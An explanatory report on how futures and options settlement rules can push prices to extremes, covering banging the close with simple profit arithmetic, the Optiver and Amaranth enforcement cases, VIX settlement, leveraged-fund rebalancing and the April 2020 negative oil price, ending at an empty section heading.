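# Settlement Rules, Automated Trading and Extreme Prices

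## How a contract's settlement rule can move its price

A large harvest lowers the price of corn. Traders call the harvest, demand, storage and everything else that affects an asset's worth its fundamentals. The price of a contract on corn can also fall when the fundamentals haven't changed, because the contract is about to end and its holders must get rid of it by a deadline. That deadline comes from the settlement rule, the written term that sets a contract's final price or requires someone to deliver. The rule has no visible effect on most days, but in several markets over the past two decades it has pushed prices to extremes while software did much of the trading.

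### Futures, options and how they end

A derivative is a financial instrument whose price depends on the price of something else, called the underlying. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates many of these markets, describes a futures contract in its *Futures Market Basics* as an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a future date, with the price and amount agreed at the outset. The buyer is "long" and gains if the price rises, and the seller is "short" and gains if it falls. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) at a stated price, the strike. A binary option pays a fixed sum or nothing. *Event contracts* (Moran, Samuel and Palleja, 2025) explains that the event contracts on prediction markets are also binary options. A typical one pays $1 if a stated event happens and $0 if it does not, and its rules name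 in advance the information source that will determine the outcome.

A contract expires when it stops trading and the two sides pay or deliver. Until then, the exchange sets an official value for each future every day, called the settlement price, and moves collateral to match. If the settlement price of corn rises by five cents a bushel, the shorts must post another five cents for every bushel they have sold. Open interest is the number of contracts not yet closed.

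Under physical delivery, anyone who still holds a position at expiry must deliver or accept the goods. Under cash settlement, only the difference in money changes hands, and the CFTC's *Futures Glossary* adds that the contract must specify how to calculate it. Most traders in deliverable contracts leave before expiry, usually by "rolling", which means closing their position in the expiring contract and opening the same position in a later one. A trader who is still long going into the "first notice day" can receive a delivery assignment, as CME Group's *Physical Delivery vs. Cash Settlement* explains, and anyone with a position at the close of the last trading day enters the delivery process.

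When a future expires, its price should equal the spot price, which is the price of the goods for immediate delivery. Seamon, of the exchange operator CME Group, explains why in a research paper on wheat. If spot wheat is cheaper than the expiring future, a trader can buy wheat, sell the future and deliver the wheat. If spot wheat is more expensive, the trader can buy the future, take delivery and sell the wheat. Both trades earn a sure profit, and enough such trades bring the two prices together.

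That argument depends on traders being able to move, store and finance the goods, and it sometimes fails. Adjemian, Garcia and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Convergence in Domestic Commodity Futures Markets*, found that during most of 2005 to 2010 expiring US corn, soybean and wheat futures settled far above cash prices in the delivery markets. Cash settlement avoids this problem because the contract's final value is set equal to a reference price, but anyone who can move the reference price can then change what the contract pays.

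### Ways to make a settlement price

An exchange can base a contract's settlement price on the last trades, an average over a longer period, the result of an auction, or a figure from an outside source. The settlement window is the minutes or seconds that count toward that price.

Chicago's corn futures show how a short settlement window in a thin market can affect trading and prices. Until 25 June 2012, the settlement price was the weighted average of trades that brokers made on the exchange floor in the last minute of the day. Trades on the electronic platform did not count. Onur and Reiffen (2018), in *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, found that about 12% of the day's floor volume traded in that minute. If trading had been spread evenly over the session of three and three-quarter hours, the share would have been less than half a percent. The last minute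 also accounted for about 4.5% of electronic volume, so some of the rush was ordinary end-of-day trading. But when the exchange began to count electronic trades too, last-minute trading dropped sharply on the floor and hardly changed on the electronic platform. Prices also became less likely to jump just before settlement and reverse by the next morning.

The settlement window can also fall at the start of a day. Options on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index settle on the opening prices of the index's shares, and only about 4% of a day's trading by value happens at the open, according to Optiver's *How Japan's settlement price methodology impacts option expiry*. On 12 January 2024 the settlement price came out 680 points, or more than 1.9%, above the Nikkei future. The gap affected about 66,000 contracts and produced gross gains or losses of $285 million, and holders had been unable to trade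 the options for the previous 18 hours. In Optiver's account, a lopsided set of orders in a thin market is enough to cause such a gap without manipulation. Optiver proposes settling on closing prices instead, but it is a trading firm that wants more trading in these options, so it has an interest in the change.

Averaging a settlement price over many moments reduces the effect of any single trade. Hong Kong's index options settle on the average of 66 snapshots of the index, taken every five minutes throughout expiry day, so a push that lasts a minute affects at most one snapshot. But the contract also responds less to the market as the day goes on. According to Optiver's *Improving settlement for Hong Kong's weekly index options*, 55 of the 66 snapshots have been taken by three in the afternoon, so later moves in the index can affect only the remaining sixth. Trading in the weekly options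 drops by about 30% on expiry day, and Optiver would prefer an average over the last five minutes. A snapshot average is a time-weighted average price, which counts each moment equally, whereas a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) weights each price by the amount traded at it, so a trader who pushes the price with large orders also adds weight to the prices he has pushed.

A closing auction pools orders and finds the single price at which the most shares change hands. The Paris Bourse adopted closing auctions in 1996 and 1998 because, in a phrase quoted by Onur and Reiffen, "a few, relatively small orders" could shift its settlement prices. Later measurements showed that market quality in Paris had improved. India adopted a closing auction in 2026. An auction also needs enough orders to produce a sound price, since Tokyo's opening prices come from an auction too and can still be unsound.

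When a contract settles on a number from outside its own market, whoever supplies that number may be able to distort it. LIBOR, an interest rate to which banks tied contracts worth trillions of dollars, came from a daily survey of a few banks, some of which held positions that gained or lost value depending on the result. Deutsche Bank agreed to pay the CFTC $800 million in one of the resulting cases. Prices set by a committee can also be distorted. In 2003 it emerged that the president of First West Trading, a member of the committee that set settlement prices at the New York Board of Trade, had influenced them so that the firm could avoid posting collateral. At true market prices First West owed $4.5 million instead of $700,000, and it defaulted. Crypto venues often use an oracle, a service that combines prices from many exchanges into one figure. It is hard to feed an oracle false prices,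 but its figure will still reflect a price that somebody has pushed by trading.

Under any settlement method, the trades that determine the settlement price are often tiny compared with the contracts that depend on it. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. The futures settled to a price index based on about 1.4 million MMBtu (a unit of heat) of weekly trades, while their open interest was above 75 million MMBtu for many delivery months, more than fifty times as much.

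### Forced trades, mis-modelled rules and exploited rules

A forced trade is one that a rule, mandate or formula requires at any price. Physical delivery is the classic source, because a short who does not want to deliver must buy the contract back. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) explains how a large long can use this to create a corner. The long demands more grain than the delivery town holds. The shorts then have to haul grain from further and further away, at a rising cost per bushel, and each will pay up to that cost to buy back a contract instead. Pirrong counted 124 such episodes in the United States between 1867 and 1921. They were risky for the longs, who ended up owning grain in a town that no longer needed it and often sold it at a loss, which traders call "burying the corpse". Delivery can also force longs to sell if they have nowhere to put the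 goods, as happened to holders of US oil futures in April 2020, when the price fell below zero.

Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, doubts the reformers who often propose cash settlement as the cure for corners. For any cash-settled contract, one can design a deliverable contract that a large long would find harder to corner, though large shorts would find it easier to manipulate. The safer rule therefore depends on whether the large traders are long or short. For contracts on the shares of companies in a takeover, *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact* (2026) favours delivery. A broker who sells a cash-settled contract buys shares as a hedge at the start and has to sell them at settlement, whereas under delivery the broker hands them to the client. Zhang, by contrast, finds that his analysis of manipulation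 under cash settlement applies unchanged to delivery.

An automated system mis-models a settlement rule when it represents the rule wrongly or leaves it out. Suppose a program hedges a Hong Kong index option that is almost certain to pay out. At three in the afternoon on expiry day, only a sixth of any further move in the index will reach the settlement price. A program that still counts the whole move will hold a hedge six times the correct size and trade far too much each time the index shifts. This excess trading is a mistake that nobody forced on the program or intended to profit from.

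An agent exploits a settlement rule when it profits by moving the number on which the rule depends. The best-known form is "banging the close", in which a trader buys or sells heavily in the settlement window to benefit a larger position that settles on the result. To an outsider this can look like ordinary hedging, and nearly every large order moves the price somewhat. Zhang suggests asking whether the trades in the underlying would still make sense if the trader held no contracts, and attributing them to the contracts if they would not. This test does not require knowing the trader's intent.

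### The arithmetic of a push

A simple model shows when banging the close is profitable. A trader holds N units of a cash-settled contract and so gains N when the settlement price rises by 1. Shortly before settlement, the trader buys q units of the underlying, and each unit raises the price by k, the trader's price impact. The price rises steadily by kq, so the trader pays on average kq/2 more per unit than the original price. After settlement, the price returns to its original level and the trader resells there, losing kq²/2 on the purchase and resale.

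If the contract settles at the last price, the N units gain kq each, and the profit is k(Nq − q²/2). Buying one more unit adds kN to the contracts' gain and kq to the cost, so profit rises until q = N, where it is kN²/2. If the contract settles at the average price over the window, and the trader buys at an even pace throughout, the average rises by only kq/2. The profit is then k(Nq/2 − q²/2), which peaks at kN²/8 when q = N/2, a quarter of the maximum under the last-price rule.

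Suppose a trader holds N = 1,000 contracts and each unit bought raises the price by k = 0.01. If the contracts settle at the last price, the trader buys 1,000 units and raises that price by 10, gaining 10,000 on the contracts and losing 5,000 on the purchases, for a profit of 5,000. If they settle at an average price, the trader buys 500 units and raises the average by 2.5, gaining 2,500 on the contracts and losing 1,250 on the purchases, for a profit of 1,250.

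The same formula covers both cases. If a share w of the push reaches the settlement price, the most profitable purchase is wN and the profit is w²kN²/2.

| Settlement price and timing of the purchases | w | Best purchase | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Average, with even buying through the window | 1/2 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 60-second average, with the price up for only the last ten seconds | 1/6 | 167 | 139 |
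| Average, with all buying as the window opens and the price staying up | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the last row, averaging gives the contract no protection. It protects a contract only to the extent that the effect of a push on the price fades, so the trader has to keep paying to hold the price up.

The model also assumes that impact is linear, that the price reverts completely before the resale, and that nobody trades against the push. Full reversal is the worst case for the trader, because if the price had stayed up, the resale would have moved it back down through the same prices and recovered the whole cost. *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* (2009) treats lasting impact in full, with several strategic traders and general costs, and confirms that holding cash-settled options can give traders a reason to manipulate the stock.

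Adding an opponent changes the result much more. If a second trader is short 1,000 units and sells to push the price down, each trader's best response to the other's orders is to place larger ones. In equilibrium, both trade 2,000 units, twice what a lone manipulator would. Their orders cancel out, so the price doesn't move and neither earns anything.

The theory behind this sketch comes from Kumar and Seppi's *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"* (1990, published in a journal in 1992). The sketch takes k as given, while Kumar and Seppi derive price impact from what traders know. In their two-period model, some traders have private information about the asset, but the manipulator has none. She takes a futures position and then trades in the spot market. Others cannot tell her orders from those of an informed buyer, so they revise their estimate of the asset's worth and the price moves.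 As the number of manipulators grows, their profits fall to zero, but their trading still affects the market's liquidity.

With a binary contract, pushing the price earns nothing unless the price crosses the threshold. If the price is a distance d short of the threshold, crossing it takes d/k units and costs d²/2k. With k at 0.01 as before, a holder of 1,000 contracts that pay $1 each would find this worthwhile up to a distance of about 4.5. Pressure should therefore be concentrated in contracts whose price is already close to the threshold. Averaging multiplies the cost of crossing by 1/w², which is 4 if the buying is spread evenly and 36 if it all happens in the last ten seconds of a one-minute window.

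In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) tested these ideas on a contract that the prediction market Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and until August it settled on a single oracle reading. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about half in the final ten seconds of each period. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods that were near even odds. In those periods, a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by news would have lasted.

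Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of periods with the most lopsided closing burst. A side with odds of 90% or better lost 34% of the time when the burst ran against it, compared with 1% in other periods. In the flagged periods, 821 wallets made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The evidence on intent is indirect, because the selection is based on order size and on who profited, and any large late order will overturn some results. But hedging is a poor explanation, because the seller of a nearly decided contract has almost nothing to hedge.

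On 14 August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the same test made $7.4 million in the flagged periods. In the 79 days from the 14th, they made $8,000. Some of that drop was inevitable, because Dai and colleagues had chosen the wallets for their earlier winnings. The success rate of late pushes does not have this problem, and it fell too. A late burst against a side with odds of 90% or better overturned it 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% after, compared with 2.0% in ordinary periods. That is much steeper than the one-quarter fall that buying evenly would predict, and closer to the 36-fold penalty on a late push. Some order flow moved earlier into the averaging window, but it did not gather in the close contests.

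The length of the contract also mattered. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had used the same single reading as the five-minute one, and had been the most heavily traded of its type before February. The extra order flow on Binance at its closes was about 7%, with no reversal afterwards. Bitcoin has more time to drift away from the threshold over fifteen minutes, so fewer contracts end close enough for a push on the price to decide them.

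## Pressure at the close, 2006 to 2019: oil, gas and volatility products

The owners of the Polymarket wallets pushed the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds to win bets that paid $1 a contract. Energy traders had used the same method two decades earlier, during settlement windows of two minutes or half an hour and with positions worth tens of millions of dollars. The method is unusually well documented because regulators obtained the energy traders' emails, instant messages and recorded phone calls.

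### Trading at settlement

A trading-at-settlement (TAS) order lets two traders make a deal during the day at the day's settlement price, which neither of them knows yet, plus or minus a small difference they agree on. On the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) in 2007, the difference could be at most ten ticks, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can move. Traders quoted the settlement price as 100, so a trade at 99 was one tick below it and a trade at 101 was one tick above. In crude oil a tick was one cent a barrel, or $10 on a contract of 1,000 barrels. NYMEX offered TAS for the two nearest delivery months, except on a contract's last trading day, so traders could still use it the day before expiry. US oil fell below zero on such a day, 20 April 2020.

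A fund that values its holdings at the settlement price may want to trade at exactly that price, and a dealer can take the other side. Suppose the dealer buys 1,000 crude oil contracts by TAS at 100, which means at the settlement price. That price is not yet known, and she wants to close her position by the close. NYMEX set the settlement price as the VWAP of trades between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m., so she can sell 1,000 ordinary futures during those two minutes, in proportion to the market's volume. Her average sale price then equals the settlement price, the two positions cancel, and she earns nothing beyond any tick she gained on the TAS quote.

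She can also sell some of the futures early. Say she sells 250 between 2:25 and 2:28 at an average of $60.00 and the other 750 during the window, and the settlement price comes out at $59.80. She breaks even on the 750 and earns 20 cents a barrel, or $50,000, on the 250. If the price had risen by 20 cents, she would have lost $50,000, so selling early is a gamble unless she can make the price fall, and the 750 contracts she has yet to sell give her a way to do that.

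In the simple model of a push, where each unit sold lowers the price by k, suppose the dealer sells N units at an even pace, a share f of them before the window, and the effect of her sales on the price lasts until the close. Her profit is then fkN²/2. With N = 1,000, k = 0.01 and a quarter of the sales made early, her profit is 1,250. Unlike the manipulator in the basic model, she has nothing to unwind afterwards, because her futures cancel her TAS contracts. Price moves after 2:30 therefore don't affect her profit.

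If a trader sells everything early, as the formula appears to favour, nobody is left to hold the price down during the window, and it may recover before the settlement price forms.

### Optiver and the two-minute window

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties*, filed in July 2008, alleges that the Chicago office of the trading firm Optiver tried 19 times in March 2007 to move the settlement prices of crude oil, heating oil and gasoline futures. Ten of the alleged attempts were in gasoline. Optiver now proposes changes to option settlement in Tokyo and Hong Kong.

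The routine began at six in the evening, when TAS trading for the next day opened on the electronic platform Globex. Orders at the same price filled in order of arrival, so Optiver's traders used a spreadsheet program they called the "Hammer" to enter orders rapidly and get to the front of the queue. Over the following day they built up a large TAS position, long or short. From about 2:25 they traded 20 to 30% of the offsetting futures, then traded the rest inside the window, aiming to do about 60% of it in the first minute. Another program, written in-house, showed the VWAP as it formed.

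Christopher Dowson, the head of trading in Chicago, explained in an email on 2 March that the futures they traded before the window made the profit, while those they traded during it lost money but forced the market down. Six days later he advised a colleague to push hard in the minute before the window opened and then just to "defend" the price. He said the worst outcome was "running out of power".

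A position's influence on the price depended on how much everyone else was trading. Dowson said the good money came from products in which only 300 or 400 futures normally changed hands in the two minutes, and he thought a position of about 1,000 was ideal. He expected to need about 5,000 in crude oil, but trading in the April contract was thinning out as its 20 March expiry approached. On the 15th he reported that 2,800 contracts had been a good size because the approaching expiry made the price easier to influence, and on the 19th a colleague attributed their influence with 2,200 to the expiry.

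On 16 March Optiver bought 999 crude futures just before the window and kept buying inside it. Obie (2008), in *Statement of Acting Director of Enforcement Stephen Obie*, estimated the day's profit at more than $400,000. If the purchases inside the window broke even, the profit on the early ones was about 40 cents a barrel. Dowson suspected that a competitor had lost heavily that afternoon. The competitor had apparently bought a lot of crude by TAS and sold all the offsetting futures early, which drove the price down. Optiver's buying then pushed the price above its earlier level, when the competitor had no futures left to sell.

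The CFTC alleged that only five of the 19 attempts produced artificial prices, three downward and two upward. In gasoil, a European contract similar to heating oil, a position of 2,000 contracts earned about $1,000 because, as Dowson wrote, the traders lacked the power. He and Randal Meijer, the group's head of trading, agreed to drop the plan on any day they saw someone large trading against them.

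The trading was hard to tell from hedging, because every futures trade offset a TAS contract and a dealer with a TAS position has good reason to trade in the window. The traders knew this. They considered buying more futures than they needed, to push the price further, but decided against it because it might look like manipulation. Dowson argued that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after the close, which he took as a sign of real buying. But he and Meijer also rehearsed telling investigators that they expected to trade at better prices than the VWAP, an explanation Dowson called a "fairy story". The chief executive, Bastiaan van Kempen, then told NYMEX that the firm was only making markets and hedging. Without the recordings, the CFTC would have had to rely on the early trades and on the traders' habit of choosing in the morning whether to be long or short.

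NYMEX's own surveillance detected the trading, and its inquiry in late March ended the scheme. The CFTC put the profits at more than $1 million. Five years later, the defendants agreed to pay a $13 million penalty and give up $1 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders $14 Million in Fines and Disgorgement* (2012). The order barred Dowson from trading commodities for eight years, Meijer for four and van Kempen for two. Fox Business' *Traders Unsettled by 'Milestone' Oil Manipulation Case* called it the CFTC's first major case against an algorithmic trader. The trading was only partly automated, since the software handled the queue and the running average while people chose the direction and the size.

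### Amaranth and the last half hour

Amaranth, a Connecticut hedge fund, had allegedly done something similar in natural gas a year before, but to profit from a different kind of contract. NYMEX settled each gas future at the VWAP of the final thirty minutes of its last trading day. Traders also held cash-settled swaps on other venues, mainly the IntercontinentalExchange (ICE), that paid out according to the same NYMEX price. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's lead gas trader, was short many more swaps than he held futures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the physical gas market, described his trading on three expiry days in its *Order Affirming Initial Decision and Ordering Payment of Civil Penalty* (2011).

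| Expiry day in 2006 | Short swaps | Futures sold in the window | Share of window volume | Price during the window ($ per MMBtu) | Settlement price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 14,005 | nearly 3,000 | 19.4% | from nearly 7.45 to below 7.00 | 7.11 |
| 29 March | about 15,000 | 1,300 | 15.0% | from about 7.30 to 7.18 | 7.23 |
| 26 April | 16,902 | about 2,600 | 14.4% | up to nearly 7.27, then below 7.10 | 7.20 |

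Amaranth started 24 February short 1,729 futures. It usually closed its futures positions before the settlement window, but that day Hunter told his execution trader to have plenty to sell at the close. The fund bought futures until it was long more than 3,000, and meanwhile added about 2,000 short swaps. Hunter wrote to a fellow trader that the price had to "get smashed on settle", and he called the day an experiment.

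This paid only if the swaps outnumbered the futures, as FERC noted, because averaging diluted the gain on each swap. If each swap covered the same 10,000 MMBtu as a future, a one-cent drop in the settlement price on 24 February was worth about $1.4 million to Amaranth, and selling the futures one cent lower cost it about $300,000. In April Hunter had the futures sold in the last eight minutes, after most of the window had passed. The price fell below $7.10, but the average was $7.20.

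In July 2007 the CFTC charged Amaranth and Hunter with attempted manipulation on the February and April dates. The fund settled for $7.5 million, according to the CFTC's *Amaranth Entities Ordered to Pay a $7.5 Million Civil Fine* (2009). FERC fined Hunter $30 million, but he challenged the fine and won because the appeal court held that the CFTC alone has jurisdiction over gas futures, according to the National Law Review's *DC Circuit* (2013). The court did not find that the trading had been innocent. Hunter eventually settled with the CFTC for $750,000 and, Investment Executive reported, accepted a permanent ban on trading any CFTC-regulated product during its last-day settlement period.

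These penalties were aimed at people. TAS orders remained, and so did a settlement price that formed in the last minutes before 2:30.

### The auction that settles the VIX

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 share index to move over the next month, calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. VIX futures settle in cash once a month on a special value of the index. The exchange, Cboe, calculates the ordinary VIX from the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes, but it calculates the settlement value from trades in an opening auction of the options.

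The formula uses out-of-the-money options, which would pay nothing if the index stayed where it is, and divides each option's price by the square of its strike. A one-dollar rise in the price of a put with a strike of 1,000 therefore counts four times as much as the same rise for a put with a strike of 2,000. Puts with very low strikes are cheap and trade thinly. The formula also stops adding options once it reaches two strikes in a row with no bids, so one small bid can bring several more options into the sum.

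Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, examined monthly settlements from 2008 onwards. Trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options used to calculate the VIX. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the result, including those whose influence changes abruptly because they can enter or drop out of the calculation. VIX prices also deviated sharply for short periods.

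Cboe replied that the spikes have an innocent cause. A trader whose VIX future expires loses exposure to volatility, and can replace it at the settlement auction by buying the options that the settlement formula uses. That would concentrate trading in the options where Griffin and Shams found it. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, a Cboe executive explained an unusually large gap at the settlement of 20 December 2017 by saying that many trades had executed at buyers' prices, below the midpoints that the ordinary index uses.

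Griffin and Shams had anticipated the hedging explanation. They compared puts with calls, followed open interest around the settlement, and examined a similar European contract that settles by an entirely different procedure. The results fit manipulation but not hedging. This evidence is statistical and identifies no trader, so it is weaker than the Optiver recordings, but it covers far more settlements. Cboe issued modified settlement procedures in May 2018, but it tied them to moving the options to another trading platform, so the change is not an admission of manipulation.

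The VIX formula can also produce an extreme number by itself. On 5 August 2024 the VIX rose from 23.9 to above 65 before the US market opened, while VIX futures stayed below 35. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found in *Demystify the Surge in VIX* that more out-of-the-money puts had entered the calculation.

### Price spikes on expiry mornings

The S&P 500's standard monthly options stop trading on a Thursday afternoon and settle on the third Friday's opening prices. US regulators and exchanges moved settlement from the close to the open in 1987 because they worried about how dealers adjusted their positions at the close. The settlement value combines the first trade in each of the index's shares. Some shares open minutes after others, so the value can be higher than the index was at any single moment. CME Group's *Understanding the Special Opening Quotation* found that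 it exceeded the day's high on 11 futures expiry days between March 2009 and March 2017, or one in three.

Baltussen, Terstegge and Whelan (2024), in *The Derivative Payoff Bias*, measured the pattern from 2003 to 2021. On third Fridays the settlement value was on average 18 basis points (0.18%) above Thursday's close, while on other days the average difference was close to zero. The futures climbed overnight, peaked just as the settlement value formed, and lost the gain by about noon. There was no similar pattern for options that settled at Friday's close, or in the years before 2003. Baltussen and colleagues attribute its absence before 2003 to the lack of an active overnight market in which anyone could move the price.

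By one estimate, if the index had risen overnight by its usual 0.013% each time, calls would have paid about $214 million a month less and puts about $80 million a month more. The difference amounted to a transfer of about $3.5 billion a year between buyers and sellers of these contracts.

An early version of the study suggested in 2023 that "manipulators" might be pushing up the index in thin overnight trading, though the three researchers conceded that they lacked hard evidence, according to Advisor Perspectives' *S&P 500 Options Quirk Mints Billions, Stirring Manipulation Talk* (2023). By 2024 they favoured dealers' hedging as the explanation. An option's delta is the amount of the index that gains or loses as much as the option does when the index moves slightly. A dealer who owns a call with a delta of 0.4 sells 0.4 units of the index to cancel the risk. If the call is out of the money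 and the index stands still overnight, the delta falls towards zero by morning, and the dealer has to buy the 0.4 units back. Traders call this change in delta "charm".

Baltussen and colleagues estimated that on third Thursdays dealers had to buy at least $280 million of shares overnight because of their positions, which is close to the measured $306 million excess of buying over selling. Spikes were also larger in months with more charm. But charm accounted for only 3% of the variation in overnight returns into expiry, and the researchers had to infer dealers' positions by subtracting everyone else's. They call the explanation plausible but do not rule out that others trade ahead of the dealers or push the price to benefit their own options.

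### 5 February 2018

Dealers have some freedom in how they hedge. A leveraged fund has very little. It promises investors a fixed multiple L of each day's return, so with assets A it needs an exposure of LA. If the underlying price changes by a fraction r, the assets become A(1 + Lr), while the exposure becomes LA(1 + r) without any trading. The fund now needs L times its new assets, LA(1 + Lr). The difference is what it must trade:

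LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1)rA

The trade is 2rA both for a fund that doubles the return (L = 2) and for an inverse fund (L = −1), which gains when the price falls. If the price rises 10%, an inverse fund with $1 billion loses $100 million. It then has $900 million of assets but a short position of $1.1 billion, so it must buy $200 million to cut the position to $900 million. A double-long fund of the same size gains $200 million and needs $2.4 billion of exposure. It holds $2.2 billion, so it must also buy $200 million. Both funds buy after a rise and sell after a fall, even though their investors have opposite views of the market.

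The funds also trade at the same time. Each must deliver a multiple of the return from one day's closing value to the next, so it must reset its exposure around the time the closing value is set. Anyone who knows the funds' assets and the day's price change can work out their orders in advance and buy first.

The funds' purchases can raise the price, which requires them to buy more. Let each dollar of buying raise the price by a fraction c, and let r₀ be the rise that would have happened without the funds. The final rise is r = r₀ + 2crA, which gives r = r₀/(1 − 2cA). If buying an amount equal to the funds' assets, A, would raise the price by 25%, then cA = 0.25 and the rise doubles. When 2cA reaches 1, the formula has no solution. The price then climbs until other traders step in to sell or the rise reaches 100%, at which point the inverse funds have lost all their assets.

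On Monday 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4% and the VIX jumped 20 points, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987 and well beyond what a fall of that size in shares would normally bring. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, used a model to attribute most of the increase to dynamics inside the markets for equity options and VIX futures, and little to changed expectations of volatility. Average open interest in VIX futures had grown from 180,000 contracts in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017, and issuers of volatility funds and notes were among the growing users. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?* on the Bank of England's staff blog, also linked some of the rise to the funds' rebalancing. She pointed out that measures of volatility in currencies and interest rates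 had moved by much less.

The best-known casualty was XIV, an exchange-traded note from Credit Suisse that paid the inverse of the daily return on short-term VIX futures. Such a note is a debt of the bank whose value follows a formula. Under XIV's terms, the bank could redeem all the notes, and in some circumstances had to, if their value during the day fell to 20% or less of the previous day's closing value. A rise of about 80% in the futures would cause such a fall. After such a rise, an inverse product that started the day with $1 billion would have $200 million left and need to buy $1.6 billion of exposure.

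XIV's last market price on the Monday was $99. Its closing value by the formula was $4.22, according to Fox Business' *Amid Volatility Surge, Credit Suisse Terminates VelocityShares ETN*. Credit Suisse (2018) then announced that the clause had taken effect, with the final valuation expected on 15 February, so investors could not wait for volatility to subside. The prospectus, which any buyer could have read, had warned that a one-day rise of more than 80% would very probably trigger termination.

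This did not require manipulation. The funds had to buy whether or not other traders bought ahead of them, as some may well have done. A formula determined the size of the funds' purchases, and the definition of a day's return determined the timing.

### Misconduct, niche products and ordinary selling

By 2019 officials had treated pressure at the close in oil and gas as misconduct, and had blamed the events of February 2018 on product design. The Optiver case ended in fines and bans, and the CFTC's enforcement director spoke of traders using "sophisticated means" to gain an unlawful advantage. The BIS (2018) concluded that complex and leveraged products can create and amplify market jumps. Under either explanation, an ordinary contract with honest traders can seem safe.

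Harold de Boer, head of research at the futures investment firm Transtrend, disagreed. His 2019 paper *The market is not a shop* began with US crude oil on 28 June 2019, the last business day of the week, the month and the quarter. The price fell 1.3% in the 15 minutes before the 2:30 settlement, with no news about supply or demand. He found the same pattern in nickel on the London Metal Exchange, which fell 3.3% in the ten minutes before settlement on 30 September, also the last business day of a quarter.

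He doubted that most such moves are intentional manipulation and attributed them instead to price-insensitive execution, meaning orders that must trade at any price, such as those from programs that spread an order over time to match the VWAP. In a textbook market, a falling price draws in buyers and discourages sellers until the two sides balance. A seller who will sell at any price has a vertical supply curve, and a buyer who will buy at any price has a vertical demand curve. Vertical lines do not cross, so if every order were price-insensitive, no price would balance them. The more price-insensitive orders there are, the further the price has to move before a price-sensitive trader steps in.

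De Boer also explained why sellers would choose the worst moment. Many trading desks compare their results with the settlement price and count selling above it as a good result. On 28 June, 80% of the volume in the last 15 minutes traded above the settlement price, and in nickel all of it did. Most of the sellers could therefore report that they had beaten the benchmark, although their own selling had lowered it. Optiver made money from the same gap between the price of early sales and a settlement price that later sales had pushed down, at the expense of the other side of its TAS contracts. The desks get a favourable score from that gap, and their clients receive the lower price.

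De Boer had data on prices and volumes but not on individual orders, so he could not show who sold or why. Some of the selling may have come from dealers offsetting TAS positions. Transtrend also had an interest in the result, since it trades futures and would gain from calmer settlements. But the mechanism is credible even if regulators find no culprit, because many funds have the same reason to trade at the same price at the end of a quarter, and their programs will all sell into the same few minutes.

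De Boer was especially critical of TAS, which he saw as a way for traders to avoid negotiating a price. Exchanges had told him that trading on the settlement price was a legitimate right and that they would discipline anyone who abused it. He replied that the aims of an indisputable settlement price and unlimited trading at that price conflict, and that any real improvement would have to make such trading harder for everyone, including traders who had done nothing wrong.

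## Oil below zero, 20 April 2020

De Boer argued against price-insensitive selling using price falls of 1.3% and 3.3%. On Monday 20 April 2020, ten months after the first of those falls, US crude oil futures opened at $17.73 a barrel and settled at minus $37.63. At a negative price, the seller pays the buyer to take the contract. Someone who bought one contract of 1,000 barrels at Friday's settlement price of $18.27 and sold it at Monday's lost $55,900, about three times the purchase price. The contract had never traded below zero in its 37 years.

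People still dispute why the price fell below zero. Some blame the pandemic, which left the world with more oil than it could use or store. Others blame the contract's settlement rules, which drew many sellers into a few minutes of thin trading. Plaintiffs in a Chicago lawsuit blame a group of traders from Essex, England, who made more than half a billion dollars that day.

### Delivery at Cushing

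The fullest public account of the day is the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020). The contract covers 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a light crude oil. Buyers who hold it until it expires take delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma, a junction of pipelines and storage tanks, so they need access to a pipeline and somewhere to put the oil. Refiners and oil merchants usually have both, but a hedge fund or a bank's retail customer has neither and must sell before the contract expires.

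The May 2020 contract stopped trading on Tuesday 21 April. NYMEX had made June the "active" month the previous Friday, so on Monday the 20th it calculated May's settlement price by adding June's settlement price to the average price of May–June calendar spreads traded between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time. A calendar spread is a single trade that buys one month and sells another, and its price is the difference between the two months' prices. *Black to Negative* (2020), a paper on the options hidden in commodity contracts, gives June's closing price on the 20th as $20.43. The spread settled at minus $58.06, so May settled at minus $37.63.

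Monday's price also mattered outside NYMEX. CFTC Commissioner Berkovitz (2020) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* that many producers and refiners sell physical oil under contracts that refer to WTI's settlement price on the second-to-last trading day. ICE also lists a cash-settled WTI contract that mirrors the NYMEX settlement price. Its holders would never have had to store oil, but the negative price in Oklahoma cost them as much as it cost holders of the NYMEX contract.

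### From $17.73 to minus $37.63

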